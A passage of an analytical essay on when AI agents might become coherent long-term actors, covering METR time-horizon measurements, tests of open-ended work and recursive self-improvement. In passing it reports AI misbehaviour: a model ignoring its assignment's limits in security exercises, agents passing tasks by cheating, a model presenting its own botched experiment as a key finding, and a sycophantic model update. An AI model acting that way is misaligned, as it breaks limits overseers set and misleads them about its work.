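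Training that rewards deference to users can make a model's behaviour depend on who is using it. When users rate answers, a model can score well by agreeing with a cautious investor in one conversation and a reckless one in the next. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become excessively flattering, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' ratings. Consistency training works against this by teaching the model to ignore the user's opinion where it should make no difference, so a model's coherence depends on how its developer balances the two kinds of training. Deference to a fixed ranking of instructions, like the one in the *Model Spec*, is less of an obstacle to coherence because a model can apply the ranking the same way everywhere.

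Customers want control as well as autonomy. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for users whose agents stop before the work is done and for users who approve steps along the way. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy and Claude carrying it out. A company that sells agents on these terms gains a lot from coherence within a task but little from an agent that has its own view of the strategy. Coherence across tasks is therefore the property the market is least certain to produce, unless agents that find their own work become as common as Alberti expects.

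### Designs that are not agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services rather than one coherent agent. One service might design proteins, another might check the designs for toxicity, and others might develop new services. Each would do a bounded job with limited time and resources, and people would choose which results to use. Drexler argued that these services could together do almost anything, including AI research, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

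The proof projects partly support Drexler's view, since most of the agents worked on small, well-defined statements. But once software linked those small jobs to a single objective, the system as a whole pursued that objective for days or weeks. Whether a set of services amounts to an agent depends on what coordinates them. If people coordinate them, Drexler's view holds, but if customers pay for a lead agent to do it, the services become parts of a larger system that might pass the tests.

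In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative called Scientist AI. One component would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train the system to understand the world, not to act in it or please anyone. If a doctor asked whether a drug was likely to damage the liver, the system would give an estimate and have no preference about what the doctor did next.

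Someone could still turn a system like Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. That takes little more than the loop that already turns a language model into an agent. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk were too high. This would make agents safer to use, which could increase demand for them.

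Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that systems which only give advice will struggle to compete with agents, because agents act faster and can choose what information to gather. Sales of agents have grown since then, which fits his argument. Non-agentic designs could delay a coherent agentic system if governments required them or if buyers lost trust in agents after a serious accident. Otherwise, companies can build non-agentic systems and keep selling agents too.

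## How long a task can AI agents finish, and how fast is that growing?

Companies can't sell agents that run months-long projects until agents can finish that much work. The standard measure of this progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a stated probability (usually 50%). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and revised its tests twice in 2026.

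### Timing people, then testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and working out how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

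For the longer tasks, METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. They succeeded in only about half of 558 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable times and estimated the length.

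Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, with the same resources as the people. A program scored the result as a pass or a fail, with the bar set at human performance, so half-finished work usually counted as a failure. Finally, the team fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 1/2. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%.

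Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, so the odds of success are the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. The curve gives the model about a 67% chance on a half-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

### What an eight-hour horizon means

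An agent with an eight-hour horizon fails about half of eight-hour test tasks. If the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is like that of earlier models, it is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to two hours.

Also, the eight hours are the time a person would need for the task. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a horizon isn't how long an agent can work unattended. An agent might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or spend all night on a short one.

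The human time for a task also depends on which humans METR times. The people in its tests were skilled but new to each job. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software. A job that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so an employer who measures jobs by how long experienced staff take will find that agents manage much shorter jobs than their horizons suggest.

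The test tasks are also tidier than most work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that, by METR's own account, the tasks are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope and need little outside context. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unfamiliar situations and the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points, relative to what the task's length alone would predict.

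It is unclear what a very long time horizon would mean. METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. Most human projects that last months require collaboration, but METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so performance on them can't settle the question.

### From four minutes to a working week

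Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. They trusted this trend more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon without changing the slope much.

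In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The number estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set and 131 days (with an interval of 107 to 161) on the new one. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days on the new set. Estimated growth was faster on the new set because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

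The first five rows of this table come from *Time Horizon 1.1* and the last from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

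The last interval is so wide because few of the tasks were too hard for the model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this makes it very hard to tell strong models apart. She reports that of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. In January she guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By early March she thought this guess was much too low.

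METR published a new version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

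Faisal gives no confidence interval for either figure. He says most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the working-week figure may be no more precise than the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, whose interval spans a factor of 12. The two figures are consistent with earlier measurements, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Going from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, to 40 hours within a year takes 2.9 doublings, or one every four months at the slowest.

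The chart may also lag behind what companies have. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, covers public models and warns that METR may measure some late or not at all. A company could therefore have a working coherent agentic system for some time before it appears on any public chart.

### Extrapolating to a working year

If agents could finish 40-hour tasks in November 2026, reaching a 2,000-hour working year would take log₂(2,000/40) = 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 20 months, which gives mid-2028. At the older rate of seven months, it is a little over three years, which gives early 2030. The same calculation gives dates for shorter projects:

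| 50% horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| Three working months (500 hours) | 3.6 | End of 2027 | Start of 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031. The horizon has since grown much faster than expected, so even the slower rate now gives a one-month horizon before late 2028.

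A 50% chance of finishing a year's work is well below the standard of a competent professional. If the 80% horizon stays a quarter to a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it will take about two more doublings to reach 2,000 hours. That moves the dates to early 2029 at the faster rate and mid-2031 at the slower one.

The starting point matters less than the rate. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 20 hours instead of 40, every date moves later by one doubling time, either 3.6 or 7 months. A 2,000-hour horizon would arrive after 2036 only if the doubling time averaged more than 21 months, three times the figure for 2019 to 2025.

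All of this assumes that growth stays exponential. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, which has been taking a growing share of training compute. That share can grow quickly for a few years while it is small, but the pace should ease once it is large. The commentary put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet, though a trend fitted over a long period would be slow to show one.

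Growth could also speed up. METR notes that an AI able to do everything people do would arguably have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. To reach infinity, the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than exponentially. METR adds that there is little data on when or how sharply this would happen, although some forecasts depend heavily on it.

The calculation also assumes that longer tasks get harder for AI at the same rate as shorter ones did. Nobody has much evidence on this for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the January set.

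### What a re-analysis found

METR's curve treats every doubling of a task's length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI with item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same answers. They then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to how long the task takes humans.

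The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. To an AI, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is not much harder than one that takes three minutes. A slightly better model can therefore jump from a four-minute horizon to a 15-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

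Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Those are mostly older models, so the flat region is more relevant to the pace of progress in 2023 and 2024 than to today's agents. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

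They warn, however, that there may be other flat or steep regions among longer tasks. A straight line drawn from 40 hours to 2,000 doesn't account for them. If tasks between 40 and 400 hours were about equally hard for AI, a model that could manage the shortest would soon manage the longest, and the horizon might grow tenfold in one release. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the horizon could stall while models kept improving at the same rate.

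They also found that repeated attempts by one AI at one task tend to end the same way. If each attempt were an independent draw with the probability given by METR's curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. So among a hundred tasks at its 50% horizon, an agent might do 40 nearly every time, fail 40 nearly every time and vary only on the other 20. Retrying a failed task is therefore less useful to a customer than a 50% success rate suggests.

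This is slightly at odds with Hägele and colleagues' finding that models' failures vary more on longer tasks. But a pass-or-fail score can't show whether an agent that failed eight times made the same mistake each time, and METR's set includes many tasks that are either easy or far too hard for a given model.

The human times are a separate source of error. METR used an expert's value for 29% of the 228 tasks, and the rest often depend on only a few people. In late November 2026, the blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much this uncertainty affects the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If the people timed were systematically too fast or too slow, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting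 for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

A shift by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date when agents reach a working-year horizon by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias that could also change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the effect would grow with task length. METR hasn't published the data needed to test this.

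### Do companies train for the test?

AI companies can train models most easily on tasks like METR's. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, and every task in the January set came with a scoring program. If companies train on thousands of similar tasks, horizons could grow quickly without models getting much better at other work.

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models are less likely to train on them. This protects against memorized answers, but models can still train on problems of the same type.

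The messiness ratings are a better reply. If the gains came mainly from practice on tidy problems, success should have risen faster on the tidier tasks. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks by messiness and found that success on those under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between early 2023 and 2025. They also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from public software projects, with an even shorter doubling time of about 70 days. This second result is weaker evidence, because companies can train on similar problems there too, and the benchmark's estimates of human time were too low for the easiest tasks. Even the messier half of METR's tasks was tidy compared with ordinary work.

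Practice also arguably shouldn't count against a model. People become good engineers by solving many engineering problems, and an AI that improves in the same way has still improved. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. These projects would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did better on them than expected from their measured horizons. The projects were also very well specified, as were proving Fermat's Last Theorem and classifying the finite simple groups.

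The growth in horizons is therefore good evidence about software work that a program can check, but weaker evidence about work in general. In METR's November tests, models were much less capable on tasks that require judgement. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

### Which kind of coherence the horizon measures

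An agent can fail a long task because it loses track of the objective or because it doesn't know how to do part of the work. The time horizon counts both kinds of failure, but only the first concerns coherence within a task, so it helps to know how common that kind is.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model from OpenAI, and gave each a main cause:

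| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted too early | 8 | 16 |
| Made a poor plan or chose the wrong tools | 4 | 6 |
| Made an error in reasoning or arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The first two causes, both failures to keep working effectively towards the goal, account for more than half of each model's total. The newer model had nearly stopped repeating failed actions but more often quit before checking its work. It was also failing at harder tasks, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that longer horizons in that period came partly from better persistence and recovery from mistakes, and the team's reading of other transcripts supported this. Nobody has published a similar count for the models of 2026, whose remaining failures could have different causes.

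The shape of the success curve can't replace that kind of reading. A natural guess is that an agent runs a constant risk of going wrong for each minute of human work, as in the earlier example of a model that loses its objective about once in 100 steps. Its chance of success would then halve with every additional h of task length:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, this can be compared with METR's curve when β is 1:

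| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for tasks under an hour but very different for eight-hour tasks. An agent with a constant risk of going wrong throughout a task would have almost no chance of finishing one much longer than its horizon, whereas METR's curve predicts that it would occasionally succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both gave almost the same ranking of the models and similar horizons. The paper calls METR's curve a convenient form that implies nothing about how a model's reasoning breaks down.

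Even a perfect fit wouldn't show why success falls with task length. Agents might wander off task, or longer tasks might be more likely to contain a step that the model can't do at all. The unanimous results that Nguyen and Fithian found favour the second explanation, since an agent that wandered off at random would often succeed on another attempt. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to estimate the risk of failure within tasks from METR's public records, but acknowledges that the data don't verify any of the assumptions this requires.

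The time horizon can understate or overstate an agent's coherence within a task. An agent that keeps to its objective throughout but lacks a necessary skill will score too low. An agent that ignores the limits of its assignment, as Mythos 5 did in the security exercises, may still get full credit if the scorer checks only the result. METR has removed tasks that were easy to pass by cheating, but this doesn't test whether an agent respects limits that don't affect its score.

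The horizon doesn't measure coherence across tasks, because each attempt starts afresh with one assigned goal and METR scores it separately. The hospital's copy and the clinic's copy could both pass, even though they treated patients' privacy very differently. The horizon doesn't measure whether preferences are consistent either. The purchasing agent with cyclic preferences could have a horizon of any length if its tasks never made it choose among the three contracts.

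Very long tasks would make those choices harder to avoid. Someone running a project for a year has to trade cost against speed and quality hundreds of times, and an agent that kept reversing its decisions would probably waste too much work to succeed. A 2,000-hour horizon would therefore be indirect evidence of fairly consistent preferences, at least within a project. It wouldn't show whether the agent would bring the same priorities to its next project, for a customer who wanted something else.

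## Does success on measured tasks carry over to open-ended work?

Researchers measure time horizons mostly on tasks that a program can score. Much of a months-long project is *open-ended work*, whose success nobody can check quickly or automatically, such as choosing a research direction. In November 2026, OpenAI, METR and the research organization Epoch AI each published results from tasks closer to open-ended work. In all of them, agents did worse than their scores on checkable tasks would suggest.

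### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how well coding agents do the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. It scored the agents with an updated version of the method in OpenAI's September report, which has the same main title. In the September version, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in each session. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

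In October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures could overstate or understate the models' improvement, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If four-fifths of its assignments are routine, it succeeds 52% of the time. If its users come to trust it and make four-fifths of its assignments unfamiliar, its success rate falls to 28%, although the agent hasn't changed. The rate rises if researchers learn which tasks suit the agent and delegate more of those. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't separate such changes from gains in ability.

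Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also make agents look better at open-ended work than they are, because the outcomes of open-ended tasks are the hardest to establish.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Programmers can test serving code, so ease of checking isn't the only thing that affects success. Perhaps such code is difficult because it has to fit a large existing system whose requirements nobody has fully written down.

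In interviews, OpenAI researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" (low-quality machine output). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

For now, though, people mostly decide what to work on. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI said people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The success rates therefore mostly measure performance on tasks that someone has already defined.

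### Tasks that need judgement

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that require the same kind of judgement as AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing an evaluation is hard because the designer has to foresee how a model might pass without having the skill being tested. For example, a model might pass a bug-finding test just by searching for a familiar pattern.

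METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Apparently an evaluation can reach that bar even if METR wouldn't use it.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The November task probably used LMCA, the dataset METR (2026) had used to test Opus 5.5 in September. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 560 texts that each take a position and 1,461 arguments against them, in fields such as decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated the arguments on seven scales, including strength and correctness. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts don't fully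 agree, so the dataset's creators put the highest achievable score at about 85.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain why they built such tests. They hope AI will help people understand and plan for its risks, but many of the tasks involved lack practical feedback. The score does not measure whether a model's standards are consistent, since a model could apply one standard to every argument and still score badly because the experts use a different one.

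Agents also have to use judgement during a job. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it focused on poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

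METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If experts have to read and score every answer, a test can't include hundreds of tasks with repeated attempts at each.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It judges the models by the criteria it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October, the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra alongside four other models, and none of the six met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

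A model that scores 65% hasn't necessarily taken over 65% of the job, because somebody still has to find and fix the faults. Hong and colleagues also note that models may be meeting the easier criteria. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite being given many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

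Epoch has partly automated making basic charts, and it removed that task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing mastered tasks, the average score will rise more slowly than the models' usefulness to Epoch. In an earlier test, Epoch's Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he tried from his own job, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

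OpenAI's own tests show similar unevenness. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 41% on internal data science tasks, and 50% on internal design tasks. These scores aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 83% in mathematics and 47% in design, so the newer model improved much more in mathematics than in design, where it gained under three points.

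### Naam's comparison

Naam tries to measure the gap. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to estimate the 80% time horizon that METR would measure for a model with a given score. He compares this estimate with the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He makes a similar comparison with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.

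| Estimated horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| From the ECI, for the leading models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The middle row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal figures, a model that benchmarks suggest can do 6.6 hours of work with 80% reliability manages only 12 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks or the scenario implied.

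The choice of 80% makes the gap look larger and the growth look slower. To see why, one can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
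| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months while the 80% horizon barely moved, because success came to depend less on task length. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March but cut them by only 37% in October. When length matters less, an agent's success rate rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, so it reaches 80% only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

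The 80% figure is also sensitive to small changes in the data because it lies far outside their range. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Even the 50% horizons differ about 18-fold, from OpenAI's 2.2 hours to the working week reported for METR's latest tests.

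### How much do the replies explain?

One of three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. METR's horizons are based largely on software work, and a model can have a high ECI because it is good at mathematics. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra had the highest overall score, at 166. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, below Fable 5.1's 167.

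This objection explains little of the 33-fold gap, which is five doublings. Using 164 instead of 166 only halves Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162. The 6.6-hour estimate also fits the reported measurement fairly well, since METR's 80% horizons have usually been a quarter to a fifth as long as its 50% horizons.

A better objection is that ratios of task length may not reflect differences in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes. The internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes both fall within that range. If research tasks follow the same pattern, 30-minute tasks are almost no harder than 12-minute ones. That would account for a factor of 2.5 and leave a gap of about 13-fold.

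Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched the models on both sides. At most, it could explain why the ratios are about four times larger when he uses the leading models instead.

It is also hard to check how well agents work inside Anthropic. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Fable 5.2's failure to meet Epoch's standard suggests Anthropic's models have trouble with open-ended work too.

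The remaining objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to speed up code that can't run any faster, or to find a bug in a program that has none. If 10% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's groups were impossible, excluding them would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain a factor of about two or three, but OpenAI's published success rates don't show how common they are.

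Differences in how people measure human time may explain more than any of these. METR times people who are new to each job, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the software. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a job METR would count as ten hours might count as half an hour to two hours at OpenAI. That alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

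These corrections overlap and nobody has measured them well, so multiplying them would be misleading. They could plausibly account for most of Naam's ratio. His conclusion is still right for an employer, since the corrections don't help agents finish any more of its work. Models also fell short on open-ended work in METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's test, neither of which depends on his ratio.

The internal data are a poor basis for predicting dates. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach a 2,000-hour working year in late 2030, more than two years later than METR's faster trend implies. Extending the 80% horizon's growth gives a date in the mid-2040s. But if October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the same method would give 2034, more than a decade earlier.

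### Working without quick feedback

In several of these cases, the agent misjudged its own work. Astra mistook a flaw in its experiment for a discovery, and Mythos 5 chose poor measures of its success. Models trained by reinforcement learning are likely to have this weakness because they get much less practice on tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

How quickly an agent discovers its mistakes can matter more for coherence within a task than how often it makes them. Suppose an agent takes a wrong turn once every 20 hours of work, on average, and continues until a check reveals the mistake. With a check every hour, it wastes about 2.5% of its time. If the only check comes after 160 hours, it spends about 140 of them building on a mistake. It makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases and never abandons its objective, but in the second case most of its work no longer serves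 that objective. An agent that could reliably judge its own progress would do the missing checks itself.

Mistakes also spread to later work. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The error was found quickly because readers can check a proof line by line, whereas a mistaken research strategy might look reasonable for a year.

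The professional standard allows an agent some feedback. People on long projects have managers and colleagues who notice when they go astray, but they can usually work for days between reviews and know when to ask for one. OpenAI found that in the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents fall well short of the standard if they need steering that often.

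Models have become better at remembering their goals. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a message sent partway through a job as a new goal and lost track of the original request, whereas Astra can take in new requirements without dropping the broader task. To stay coherent within a task, an agent must also recognize whether its work is bringing the goal closer. Completing longer tasks with checkable results is therefore not enough to show that an agent can stay on course for months of open-ended work.

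Poor judgement is less of an obstacle to the other two tests. A model that always prefers cluttered graphs is consistent, and it could carry that preference from one task to the next. But its designs would not be competent, and a coherent agentic system has to pursue its goals competently as well as consistently.

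## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI progress is speeding up, extending past trends gives too late a date for the first coherent agentic system. AI companies now use their models to do AI research, which could produce better models sooner, and those models could then do more of the next round of research. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*, and it is the main factor that could bring the date forward.

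### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Two things determine whether the loop gathers speed. Let s be how many times faster each generation of models makes research than the generation before it did. Let d be how many times more work each advance takes than the last one of the same size, since researchers use up the easy ideas first. The time between generations then changes like this:

next interval = last interval × d / s

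If the first generation takes 12 months, the outcome depends on which number is larger.

| | s | d | Months for successive generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop accelerates | 1.5 | 1.2 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |
| Progress stays steady | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| The loop fades | 1.2 | 1.5 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |

The formula leaves out growth in staff and computing power, which offsets part of d. Under the formula, one large gain isn't enough to keep the intervals shrinking. A model that doubles the speed of research shortens the next interval, but if its successors add nothing further, s falls back to 1 and the intervals start to lengthen.

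Computing power can also hold the loop back. An agent might write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to wait for chips and then run. If AI makes a share f of research time k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

When f is one half, making that half twice as fast speeds up research by a factor of 1.33. Making it 12 times as fast gives 1.85, and making it instantaneous gives only 2. Each better model therefore adds less than the one before, and s moves towards 1. Researchers can partly avoid this limit by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, and AI may find ways to train models with less computing power.

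### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic could decline requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

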